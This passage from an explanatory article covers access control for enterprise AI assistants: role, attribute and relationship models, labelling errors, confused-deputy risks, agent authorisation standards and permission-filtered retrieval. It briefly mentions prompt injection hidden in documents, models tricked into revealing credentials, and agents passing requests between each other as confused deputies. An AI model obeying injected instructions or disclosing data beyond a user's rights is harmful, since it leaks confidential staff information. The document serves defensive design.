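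A single file can also mix open and restricted material. The reorganisation memo might have eleven pages of background that any employee could read and one page that names the jobs to be cut. One label for the whole file either blocks the eleven harmless pages or exposes the sensitive one. The assistant's software already splits documents into passages, so a company could label each passage separately, but at ten passages per document it would have ten million labels to keep correct.

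A document's access label can become wrong even if nobody edits the document. A reorganisation memo, for example, is confidential until the company announces its plans, and afterwards every employee may need to read it. Software that reviews a label only when somebody edits the document will miss this change, so someone has to record an expiry date for the label or remember to update it.

Finally, copies and summaries lose the labels of their sources, as when Helen copies a salary into a document that Sara may read. An AI assistant makes this more common, because every saved summary is a new document built from old ones. A cautious rule would let someone read a summary only if she may read all of its sources. In our company, a summary of the salary table and the reorganisation memo would then be open only to Helen. A summary that also drew on the price list would be open to nobody, since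 no role may read all three documents. Applied strictly, the rule makes the company's most useful summaries unreadable, but relaxing it means that somebody has to judge each summary individually.

### Ten thousand wrong labels

Suppose the company has labelled its million documents, and 1% of the labels are wrong. That leaves 10,000 errors. Their effect depends on their direction. Let 50,000 documents be truly restricted and 950,000 be open to all staff, with the same 1% error rate in each group:

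| | Labelled restricted | Labelled open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly restricted | 49,500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Truly open | 9,500 | 940,500 | 950,000 |

The 500 restricted documents labelled open can cause false permits, and the 9,500 open documents labelled restricted can cause false refusals. A metadata filter that worked perfectly would still produce both errors, because it would enforce the wrong labels.

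The false refusals are more common, and they weaken security as well as waste time. O'Connor and Loomis point out that employees with too little access look for ways around the system, such as using a colleague's account. The records then show the wrong person opening the file.

The 500 exposed documents are hard to find because they are mixed in with 940,500 documents correctly labeled "open". Only about one in 1,900 is mislabeled, so an auditor who checked a random sample of 1,000 would more likely than not find none of them.

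Without an assistant, a mislabelled salary table could sit unopened for years in a folder that nobody browses. An assistant searches every document labelled open each time it receives a question, so the first employee to ask what engineers earn is likely to get the table. The chance of a leak is therefore much higher than one in 1,900 for questions about sensitive subjects, and lower for other questions.

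### Rules over attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the 4,000 roles with a rule that compares facts about the user with facts about the document:

permit reading if
- user.department = document.department, and
- user.region = document.region, and
- user.grade ≥ document.grade, and
- document.project ∈ user.clearances

The rule uses the same 39 values but does not list their combinations. When the company opens an eleventh region, the rule still works once the region appears in the staff and document records, so nobody has to create 400 new roles. The rule can also depend on circumstances that a role does not capture, such as the time of day.

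The best-known standard language for such rules is XACML, from the industry consortium OASIS. XACML rules are written in XML, a text format designed for machines, and a companion language called ALFA makes them easier to read. The standard also divides the work between components. When Felix opens a file, an enforcement point in the application sends his request to a decision point. The decision point gets any facts it lacks from information points, such as the HR database, evaluates the rules and returns a decision, which the enforcement point carries out. Several rules may apply to the same request and conflict, so whoever writes a policy must also choose how to combine them. For example, under "deny overrides", a request is denied if even one rule denies it, however many permit it. This makes exceptions easy to write, but one careless prohibition can cut off access that many other rules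 were meant to grant.

ABAC removes most of role engineering but makes labelling harder. Each document needs four values, so the company has to keep four million values correct. If 1% of each kind are wrong and the errors are independent, about 3.9% of documents (1 − 0.99⁴), or more than 39,000, have at least one error. The HR database also becomes part of the security system, because recording someone's department wrongly there gives them the wrong access.

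Auditing becomes harder too. A program can still list everyone who may read the salary table by evaluating the rule for each employee, but if the rule depends on the time or the user's location, the list may change during the day. O'Connor and Loomis name this as a drawback of ABAC, along with inconsistent attribute definitions across systems and the large number of rules a real policy may need. Few policies are as simple as the single rule above, because each exception, such as a German auditor who reviews French accounts, needs another rule or attribute.

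*Mining Domain-Based Policies* (2023) notes that deriving a smallest set of ABAC rules from existing permissions is also NP-hard, so moving from roles to attributes does not avoid the computational difficulty of role mining.

*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) compared role-based access control (RBAC) with attribute-based access control (ABAC) on synthetic requests for a system in which students submit and review homework. Only the author may submit a piece of work, nobody may review their own, and nobody may grade it until it has two reviews. The RBAC baseline made the right decision for 14.5% of requests and the ABAC baseline for 58.5%. These figures are weak evidence about scale, because the experiment did not vary the number of users or documents. The RBAC figure is also oddly low, since every decision was either allow or deny and random guessing would have scored about 50%. The experiment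 shows at most that roles alone are a poor way to express rules about who wrote what and which step comes next.

### Following relations

Other rules depend on a person's connection to a particular thing. In a banking example from Dimov, each account holder should see only her own account. With classical roles, this requires a separate role for each account. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) instead records who owns which account, and a single rule lets owners read their accounts.

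Google's Zanzibar, which checks permissions for services including Drive and YouTube, is the best-known system of this kind. It stores each relation as a short record that names an object, a relation and a user or group. For our company, three records might be:

- The HR folder is the parent of the salary table.
- Members of the HR group are viewers of the HR folder.
- Helen is a member of the HR group.

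The company adds a rule that anyone who may view a folder may view the files in it. When Helen asks for the salary table, the system finds that the table is in a folder, that the HR group may view that folder, and that Helen belongs to the group, so it permits the request. For a new file in the folder, the software only has to record the parent folder, so nobody has to list the file's readers.

ReBAC removes much of the labelling work for documents whose location or creator determines who may read them. The remaining work is keeping the relations correct. A mistake near the top of a chain affects everything below it, so adding the wrong group to the HR folder exposes every file inside. If employees can share files themselves, they add relations at their own discretion, which brings back the problem that roles were supposed to remove.

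Relations also change while the system is checking them. Suppose Helen removes Sara from a shared folder and then saves the reorganisation memo there. Zanzibar keeps copies of its records in data centres around the world, and a server that checked Sara's request against a copy older than her removal would let her read the memo. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a token when somebody saves new content, and later checks on that content must use records at least as recent as the token.

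Google's engineers reported in 2019 that Zanzibar stored trillions of access-control lists, handled millions of requests per second and answered 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. These figures show that software can evaluate relations at this scale, but they do not measure how many of the relations were correct.

### Labelling by machine

Software can also assign the labels. The simplest kind looks for patterns, such as the format of a payment card number. A trained classifier learns from documents that people have already labelled, and a large language model can apply a written description of each category. All of these reduce the time people spend reading. Software can relabel the whole collection when a definition changes, which would be prohibitively slow by hand.

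The company still has to define the categories, check the results and choose how cautious the classifier should be. If 50,000 of the same million documents are restricted, a classifier at a lenient setting might miss 5% of them and wrongly restrict 2% of the open ones, exposing 2,500 documents and blocking 19,000. At a stricter setting, it might miss 1% and wrongly restrict 10%, exposing 500 and blocking 95,000. Only about a third of the documents it marked as restricted would then deserve the label, and staff might learn to ignore it.

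People can review the doubtful cases. If the classifier sent them the 5% of documents it was least certain about, they would have 50,000 to check, which would take about 417 hours at 30 seconds each. They would still miss any mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

Some labels depend on facts outside the document. A classifier can recognise an insurance claim, but it can't tell whether the claim is in a particular officer's queue. It also can't tell from the text of the reorganisation memo whether the company has announced the plan yet. Classification therefore works best for attributes such as document type, and the company must get the rest from other records.

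### What each request costs

For the company with 39 attribute values and a million documents, the methods divide the costs differently:

| | Writing the policy | Labelling documents | Evaluating a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role per combination | Up to 4,000 roles | Roles that may read each document or folder | Compare the user's roles with the label |
| ABAC | One main rule, plus exceptions | Four values per document | Collect attributes and evaluate rules |
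| ReBAC | A few rules about relations | A parent folder or owner for each document | Follow a chain of records |
| Automatic classification | Categories and an error threshold | Checks and corrections | No extra work, since labelling happens beforehand |

For ordinary applications, evaluation is the smallest of the three burdens. According to figures from Schaad and colleagues, Dresdner Bank's system took about 85 milliseconds to work out a user's rights for an application, and did so 42,000 times a day. That is about one hour of computing a day for the whole bank, on 2001 hardware.

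An assistant that searches documents has a harder task, because a question could concern any of them. At 10 milliseconds per permission check, checking a million documents one after another would take almost three hours. Checking only the ten passages that best match the question would take a tenth of a second, but the user may not be allowed to read any of them.

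## Which parts of the classical model carry over to an AI assistant?

Roles, attributes and relations can all determine whether a person may open a document. An assistant instead gives the person an answer, often using its own account to read the documents. The classical model doesn't directly cover answers or access through an assistant's account, so some of its elements carry over easily and others change meaning.

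| Element | Classical model | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person who logs in | The same person, plus the assistant's own account |
| Role | A job that carries permissions | The same job, although "role" has several other meanings here |
| Permission | An operation on a named resource | Reading a document, or receiving an answer on a subject |
| Session | A login with certain roles active | A conversation, which also contains earlier answers |
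| Hierarchy | Senior roles inherit from junior ones | Unchanged for documents, unclear for subjects |
| Separation of duty | Limits on the roles one person may combine | The same limits, applied to the person behind each of the assistant's actions |
| Administrator | Someone who assigns roles and permissions | Also anyone who connects documents or writes the system prompt |

### Permission to receive an answer

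A classical permission applies to a named resource, but Sara, the sales manager, doesn't name one when she asks what a senior engineer earns. The company can still apply document permissions to the passages the assistant retrieves. Alternatively, it can define permissions by subject, so that HR partners and finance analysts, but not sales managers, may receive answers about pay.

These approaches can give opposite results. If the company has published a job advert that includes a senior engineer's salary, document permissions allow the assistant to answer Sara from the advert, while the subject rule makes it refuse, even though anyone can read the advert on the company's website.

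Suppose the salary table includes leaving dates, and twelve people in one office have the same date. Felix, the finance analyst, is allowed to read the table but not the reorganisation memo. If he asks whether anything in the table looks unusual, the assistant might point out that twelve people share a leaving date, and he would learn roughly what the memo contains. Document permissions allow this answer, but a rule against telling finance analysts about the reorganisation would forbid it.

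Limiting aggregation is still an open problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a NIST draft about AI agents, which are assistants that can also use tools, for example to send an email or change a record. It asks how to determine "whether users are authorized to access the aggregated response". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and listed limits on aggregation among the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

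Subject permissions are also harder to audit. An administrator can list the company's documents but not every question that touches on pay. "Can my budget cover two more engineers?" does not mention salaries, although a useful answer depends on them. Who can get an answer about pay therefore depends on how a model interprets each wording.

Klisura and colleagues write that the access boundaries of traditional systems "no longer hold for generative models". This is fair for material that a model has absorbed in training and for inferences like the one Felix received, but too strong for retrieved documents, because ordinary software can still control which passages enter the prompt.

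### Sessions, seniority and separate duties

Removing a user's role ends the permissions it gave in any open session, but information the assistant has already retrieved can stay in the conversation. Suppose Helen, the HR partner, asks about salaries in the morning and moves to another department at noon. Her new questions no longer retrieve the salary table, but chat software normally sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the morning's figures are still in the prompt. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a cached result can remain available after access to its source ends.

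One remedy is to check permissions again whenever the assistant searches its memory. Grafana's *Manage Assistant access with RBAC* describes an assistant, in software that monitors computer systems, that filters its stored memories of dashboards and infrastructure by the user's existing permissions. If it can't verify her permissions for infrastructure data, it denies access.

Role hierarchies carry over unchanged when software checks access to documents, because it can work out all of a user's inherited permissions before the search. A model that sees only job titles may mistake seniority for inheritance. A sales director probably ranks above an HR partner, but she inherits nothing from the HR partner role and is not allowed to read the salary table.

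Separation of duty depends on telling people apart. Suppose one employee asks the assistant to initiate a payment and another asks it to authorise the payment. If the assistant sends both requests from its own account, the payment system treats them as coming from a single user in both roles. A static constraint would block the assistant, and exempting the assistant would let one employee complete both steps. Each request therefore needs to identify the person behind it. The payment system also needs a history of earlier actions, as Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rule for payments did. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps such a history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one action at a time.

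People who may not think of themselves as administrators also do administrative work. Anyone who connects a folder to the assistant or edits its system prompt changes what staff can learn from it. Surapani and colleagues treat the organisation that deploys an agent as a separate layer of authority, because it may prohibit a request the user is otherwise entitled to make, or offer tools that a particular user is not allowed to use.

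### Four meanings of "role"

Sara's question about pay can involve four things called roles. Her job role is sales manager. The chat software labels her message with the role "user". The system prompt may tell the model to play a role, such as a friendly HR adviser. Her account may also have a workspace role that lets her search the web or upload files. Only her job role determines whether she may read the salary table.

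Message roles indicate where each piece of text came from. "System" and "developer" mark instructions from whoever built or runs the assistant, and "user" marks what the person typed. Model developers train models to follow system and developer instructions over a user's message when the two conflict. But the labels do not distinguish between employees, since Helen's and Sara's questions are both user messages. If the software adds Sara's job role to the prompt, it should take the role from her login, because the model cannot check a role that she types herself.

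A persona mainly affects how the model writes. Telling it to answer as an experienced accountant may produce more accounting vocabulary, but it does not give the model access to any accounts. A prompt such as "You are the HR assistant" could be an instruction about tone or about which questions the assistant should answer.

### What product roles control

Workspace roles are the easiest to confuse with job roles, because administrators often name them after jobs. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains how to create custom roles and set each feature, such as web search, to On, Off or Default. Default uses the workspace-wide setting. Permissions add up, as in the classical model, so if Sara's sales role has web search Off and a role from a pilot project has it On, she can search the web. An exception is Lockdown Mode, a kind of role that can restrict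 network features even when another role allows them.

These roles can control whether Sara may use an app that searches the company's file store, but she also needs permission in the file store itself. ChatGPT does not override those permissions, so a ChatGPT role called "Sales manager" doesn't determine which salaries she can see.

OpenAI has a separate set of roles for its developer platform, where programmers build their own assistants. These roles cover actions such as sending requests to models or reading and writing files, either across an organisation or within one project. A user with several roles has all the permissions they grant. When a program connects with an API key, a secret string that identifies it to the service, both the key and the user's project role must permit an action, so a key cannot expand the user's access. Role changes can take up to 30 minutes to apply on this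 platform and up to five minutes in ChatGPT.

ServiceNow, whose software handles workplace tasks such as IT requests, uses roles to control what an agent can read and change. Its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes an access-control list (ACL) for each agent that determines who may start it. Once started, the agent's permissions depend on whether it runs as a "dynamic user", with roles taken from the person who started it, or as an "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles. According to ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control*, agents are subject to the same ACL limits as ordinary users.

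In WSO2's identity-management product, administrators assign roles directly to an agent, which takes the place of the user in the classical model. This description comes from the vendor's own documentation, *Access control for agents*, which does not report how often the controls fail.

### The confused deputy

Giving the assistant its own account creates a problem that predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics, so it had permission to write in its own directory, which contained the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

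The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which it meant to use. *Proof-of-Continuity* gives a general definition, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) needs only four conditions, which Sara's question about pay can meet:

- Sara does not have permission to read the salary table.
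- The assistant does.
- Sara sends the assistant a request.
- The assistant reads the table as a result.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses nearly the same case, in which a user without access to the HR database asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user need not intend harm. Sara may just want to know what engineers earn, and the assistant chooses which documents to search.

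Hardy considered making the compiler check file names for anything sensitive, but somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Instructing an assistant not to reveal salaries has the same weakness, since each new sensitive subject needs another instruction. Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications had more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and she could not give one she did not have. An assistant can get similar protection by searching with the permissions from Sara's login, so that it cannot read the salary table when answering her.

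Agents can also confuse each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. If a sales agent asks an HR agent for pay figures on Sara's behalf, the HR agent may recognise only that the request comes from a colleague's software.

### The user's rights, the agent's rights or both

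Suppose the company builds an assistant for budget questions and gives its account access to the salary table and the price list. The assistant could act with the rights of whoever is asking, with its own rights, or only with the rights that both have:

| Assistant uses | Helen can get | Felix can get | Sara can get | False permits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rights | Salary table, memo | Salary table, price list | Price list | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
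| Its own rights | Salary table, price list | Salary table, price list | Salary table, price list | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| The intersection | Salary table | Salary table, price list | Price list | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

The error counts come from the company's original grid of five allowed and four forbidden combinations of person and document. When the assistant uses its own rights, it gives Helen the price list and Sara the salary table, so it is a confused deputy in both cases.

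Using the user's rights produces no errors in this count but gives the assistant more access than a task may need. When Helen asks for a summary of the salary table to send to Felix, the assistant can also read the reorganisation memo. A mistake by the model, or a prompt injection hidden in a document, could put the memo's contents into the summary. With the intersection, the assistant cannot read the memo, and Helen has to open it herself if she needs it.

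ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a version of the intersection. An agent running as a dynamic user gets only those of its user's roles that are on the agent's approved list. The restriction can apply in turn to a workflow, to each agent in it and to some of the agent's tools. Suppose Helen has the roles HR partner, employee and payroll approver. If the workflow's list contains HR partner and employee, and the agent's list contains HR partner and finance analyst, the agent runs only as HR partner.

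Each mask can only remove roles, but a component that runs as an AI user gets all of that account's roles, whatever Helen's are, so one such component can undo the limit. Administrators also have to switch masking on. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that otherwise agents inherit every role of the person who starts them.

Intersecting roles can be stricter than intersecting permissions. If the agent's list contains only finance analyst and Helen's only role is HR partner, the agent cannot read the salary table for her until the administrator adds HR partner to the list, even though both roles include permission to read it. ServiceNow lets each business unit add and remove its own entries, which helps when departments share an agent.

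Some tasks need rights that the user lacks, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* recommends the AI user for them. For example, Sara may be entitled to know a project's total wage bill but not anyone's salary. An assistant limited to her rights, or to the rights they share, could not read the salary table to add up the figures. The company could instead offer a fixed program that reads the table and returns only the total, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn called a transaction. Letting the assistant read the table under its own account is riskier, because the model writes the reply and may include individual salaries.

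A right to read a document does not cover everything an agent might do with it. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant needs separate authorisations to send the records to an outside processing service, to share the draft with a reviewing agent and to deliver the report to its recipient.

### Standards for agents

A system can compare the two sets of rights only if it can tell the user and the agent apart. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to their data without sharing their password. Felix would log in and approve the assistant's request, and an authorisation server would issue a token, a record that the assistant presents when it asks for a file. The token identifies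 both Felix and the assistant, and the file store must take both into account. The proposal does not require the intersection of their rights, so the company still chooses how to combine them.

Kasselman and colleagues also say that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, since an attacker could trick it into disclosing them. If Felix clicks "yes" to a confirmation request in the chat, the click does not count as authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant. They also require systems to stop using cached tokens and decisions once they learn that access has been revoked. That rule does not remove salary figures that already appear earlier in a conversation.

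The proposal leaves out the policy format and the step that turns a request in ordinary language into a list of the permissions it requires. It would therefore help a file store establish that the assistant is asking on Sara's behalf, but would not determine whether her budget question is about pay.

The framework in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues is also unfinished. According to the draft's status page, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. In August 2026, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapted the framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), would have identified the specific agent when asking for the user's consent, but it expired in February 2026 without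 a further revision.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards, including OAuth, apply to agents. Galluzzo's conference abstract, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The concept paper puts RAG outside the project's scope, so the project would not cover an assistant like our company's, which only retrieves documents and answers questions.

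## Is it enough to retrieve only the documents the user may read?

An assistant that searches with Sara's permissions cannot fetch the salary table for her, so it cannot become her confused deputy. Companies can build this with a metadata filter, which keeps forbidden passages out of the prompt. The model cannot repeat a passage it never received, whatever Sara asks or instructs it to do. The filter also makes the same decision every time, and the company can replace the language model without changing the access rules.

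Filters that interpret language do worse than exact permission checks. Liu and colleagues describe a sharp divide between the two. ARBITER's role filter scored a lower F1 than a simple static filter. Another filter, meant to protect confidential company projects, had a recall of only 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions. If recall here means the share of confidential questions that the filter caught, its false permit rate was 25.65%. A label on the project's documents would have worked equally well whether or not users named the project.

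However, the guarantee covers only the passages that the search returns, and it holds only if the labels are correct and a single person reads the answer.

### Copying permissions into the index

The file store already keeps an ACL for each document. When the software splits a document into passages and embeds them, it copies the ACL to every passage, so each passage of the salary table is labelled "HR partner, finance analyst". Sara's only role is sales manager, so the filter leaves those passages out.

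It helps if the labels name roles rather than people. When Felix moves from finance to HR, an administrator then only has to change his user assignment, whereas labels that named people would need updating on every passage he could read. Changing what a role may read takes more work because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, it affects every passage concerned. If finance analysts lose access to a folder of 5,000 documents with ten passages each, the software has to rewrite 50,000 labels.

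The company can also put its most sensitive documents in a separate index that Sara's searches never use. It then has to duplicate any document that belongs in both indexes, and the number of indexes grows with the number of role combinations.

### Filtering before or after the search

*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) classifies filters by when they run. A filter that runs before the search marks each passage as permitted or forbidden and passes the marks to the search engine. If the engine then compares the question with every permitted passage, it is certain to find the best ones.

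Large systems usually save time with an approximate index, which searches only part of the collection. One kind groups similar passages into clusters and searches the clusters nearest to the question, where it can skip forbidden passages without computing their similarity to the question. Another kind, HNSW, links each passage to similar ones and follows the links towards the question. If it skipped forbidden passages entirely, the search could end before reaching a permitted one, so it computes their similarity too but leaves them out of the results. Filtering first therefore protects the forbidden text but doesn't always reduce the computation.

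A filter can also run during the search, looking up permissions only for the passages the search reaches. This suits rules that are slow to evaluate, such as those that follow a long chain of relations between users and folders.

Filtering afterwards is the simplest method to build. The search returns the nearest passages whatever their labels, and the software discards those the user may not read. Suppose Sara may read 2% of the passages, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. If the search returns ten passages, the number left after filtering is on average

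10 × 0.02 = 0.2

The chance that none is left is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the assistant would find nothing for most of her questions. To end up with k passages on average, the search has to fetch k divided by the share the user may read:

10 / 0.02 = 500

Nearly half the time, even a search that fetches 500 results will return fewer than ten that the user may read, because ten is only the average. To get at least ten for 95% of questions, the search would need to fetch about 780.

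The extra work is considerable. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) models the time for an HNSW search as roughly proportional to the length of its candidate list, plus a small part that depends on the size of the index. A user who may read one passage in 50 needs a list of 5,000 candidates, instead of the paper's default of 100, to get comparable results.

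Permission and relevance are rarely independent, however. Sara mostly asks about sales, and she may read many of the documents about sales. Amanbayev and colleagues measure this with the ratio r between the share of permitted passages near the question and the share in the whole collection. They convert it to a score that runs from −1 to just under 1:

ρ = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

If Sara may read 40% of the passages nearest a question about discounts, r = 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, ρ is about 0.9, and fetching 25 passages would be enough. If she may read only 0.1% of the passages nearest a question about engineers' pay, r = 0.05, ρ is about −0.9, and the search would have to fetch 10,000.

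Sara may read the company's published job advert, which gives a senior engineer's salary. But if passages from the salary table, which she may not read, fill all ten places in the search results, the software discards them and the assistant reports that it found nothing. This is a false refusal, because she was allowed to see the salary in the advert.

Filtering after retrieval is also less secure, because the store has already returned the forbidden passages and one faulty check would send them to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this kind of filtering as insufficient by itself for regulated data. Its example system filters by label during retrieval, checks the results again afterwards and keeps the restricted class of documents in a separate index.

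### What speed costs in storage

The company could avoid searching forbidden passages by building a separate index for each role, but it would have to store a shared document once for every role that may read it. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, measured the storage this requires for 1,000 users and 100 roles, using permissions generated in several patterns. The table gives storage as a multiple of one shared index.

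| Permission pattern | Average share a user may read | Most roles per user | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of departments | 3.6% | 1 | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random | 5.4% | 3 | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Job functions grouped into business roles | 12.8% | 3 | 7.0× | 134× |
| The same, with more roles per user | 28.5% | 9 | 7.0× | 408× |

The embeddings alone for our company's million documents take about 31 gigabytes, at ten passages per document and 768 four-byte numbers per embedding. Seven copies would take about 215 gigabytes, and 408 copies about 12.5 terabytes.

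Zhong and colleagues designed HoneyBee to trade off search speed against storage. It starts with one shared index and splits it where the split saves the most search time per unit of extra storage. For the tree of departments, HoneyBee was six times faster than filtering after the search, with 1.4 times the storage. Their best result was 13.5 times faster with 1.24 times the memory. With random permissions it was only 1.3 times faster despite using 1.9 times the storage, because the roles' documents did not form clear groups that could be separated.

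Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, divides the collection more finely, into blocks of passages that share exactly the same set of permitted roles. It then copies or merges blocks within a storage budget. In their tests on three datasets, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee. Most of these tests allowed only 10% extra storage, so they are weaker evidence for companies that can use more. When a user could read over 80% of the collection, VEDA sent the query to a shared index with a filter, since little of the search would be wasted.

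The more important result for access control is recall, here the share of the ten best permitted passages that the search returned. Han and colleagues varied how many queries concerned material outside the user's permissions, as Sara's question about pay does. Recall stayed at 0.99 or above with VEDA, but fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 with HoneyBee and with a shared index with filtering. It stayed below 0.40 with ACORN-1, which filters while moving through a shared graph. These figures cannot be converted into false refusal rates, because a missing passage may not cause a false refusal if another passage contains the same answer. None of the methods returns a forbidden passage if its final filter and labels are correct.

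The best search method depends on the share of passages the user may read. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu et al., 2026) varied the share of passages that passed the filter from 1% to 90% and found that the relative performance of the methods changed with it. Amanbayev and colleagues found that cluster indexes often beat HNSW when few passages qualified, and that pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for searching embeddings, often used an approximate search where an exact one would have taken about as long and missed nothing. When users with narrow permissions get poor answers, the cause may therefore be the search plan, which is worth checking before blaming the language model.

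### When a right is withdrawn

Permissions copied into the index can go out of date. Suppose the index copies permissions from the file store every hour, on the hour, and an administrator removes finance analysts from the salary table's ACL at 10:05. Felix, a finance analyst, can still get salary answers until 11:00. If changes happen at random times, a revoked right lasts another 30 minutes on average, plus the time it takes to update the permissions in the index.

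The company can shorten the delay by having the file store send out each change as it happens. It can also check the permissions on the final ten passages in the file store before they reach the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes newer systems that verify permissions again at this point.

The second check catches passages that Felix may no longer read, but it cannot add passages he has just gained the right to read, because the outdated filter has already left them out. Revocations therefore take effect at once, but new permissions take effect only after the index is updated. This is better than the reverse, because a false refusal is easier to correct than a leak.

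Separate indexes complicate updates. HoneyBee changes only the indexes that contain the affected role, and when a user joins or leaves a role, it updates only a table that directs searches. Han and colleagues warn that removing many passages from one large HNSW graph can break the links between the remaining passages and force a complete rebuild. They leave efficient updating after revocations as an open problem for their own system.

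### Rights that were already too broad

A metadata filter enforces existing permissions, even when they are too broad. If someone once shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company, the filter will let Sara's assistant read them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a 2024 news report that Copilot customers had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Copilot is designed to return only what the user can already access, so overly broad permissions are a likely explanation.

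The assistant's own search can help to find such documents. An administrator can log in with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask about salaries, dismissals and takeovers. This is more efficient than checking random documents, but it finds only documents on subjects the administrator thinks to ask about.

A case from early 2026 involved a different kind of permission. Companies can put a confidentiality label on an email and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing items with that label. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using such emails in its answers anyway. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected,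 but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that threads in Sent Items and Drafts presumably included incoming messages too.

Microsoft fixed the error and said that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). If so, the bug did not give one employee another's mail, and it caused no false permits under the mailbox permissions. But every summary of a labelled email was a false permit under the company's policy for Copilot, which denied the assistant material that the employee could open herself. The coverage does not give the number of affected emails, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The case also shows that exact filters are not always reliable, because ordinary software skipped a rule for two folders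 for weeks without any model misjudging anything.

### Mixed passages and linked documents

Labelling passages separately does not help if one passage contains both open and restricted facts. Suppose a paragraph of the reorganisation memo describes the new office layout and names two people who will lose their jobs. The filter must pass the whole paragraph or none of it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes filtering at the level of entities, such as names and amounts, which could remove the two names and keep the rest. But software must first recognise which names are sensitive in this context, which brings back the errors that exact labels avoid. The company could instead rewrite the paragraph as two, one open and one restricted.

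Some assistants follow links from one document to others. Sara's price list might link to a customer's contract, and the contract to a finance report. Sara may be allowed to read the price list but not the finance report, so the software has to check her permissions at every step. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that does this.

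The filter does not check what a permitted passage contains, either. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that everybody may read, and the filter will pass them to the model. The filter also does not limit how much an authorised user can extract. Liu and colleagues observe that preventing all unauthorised retrieval does not determine what happens when the user is authorised. Felix may read the salary table for budgeting, but the company may not want the assistant to copy all of it into an email.

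### Knowledge that never passes through the filter

Some information reaches the answer without retrieval. If the company fine-tunes a model on the salary table, the model may reveal pay information to Sara even when the search returns nothing. It might paraphrase that information, so checking for copied text would not be enough. Bhatt and colleagues add that data loss prevention tools cannot determine whether an answer came from training documents the user is not allowed to read.

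Under the strict rule they propose, a user may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every sensitive document in its training data. The model then can't reveal anything from that data that she isn't allowed to read. A company therefore has to choose a set of documents and a group of people who may all read every document in the set. Mathematicians call this pairing a biclique.

Finding the largest one, measured by the number of documents times the number of people, is NP-complete. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL, their program collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds any other people who may read all of those documents. It discards results with too few documents or people and keeps the one with the largest product. Here is the method for our company, including the staff handbook that everyone may read:

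| Starting ACL | Training documents | People who may use the model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook: everyone | Handbook | Helen, Felix, Sara | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Salary table: Helen, Felix | Salary table, handbook | Helen, Felix | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Memo: Helen | Salary table, memo, handbook | Helen | 3 × 1 = 3 |
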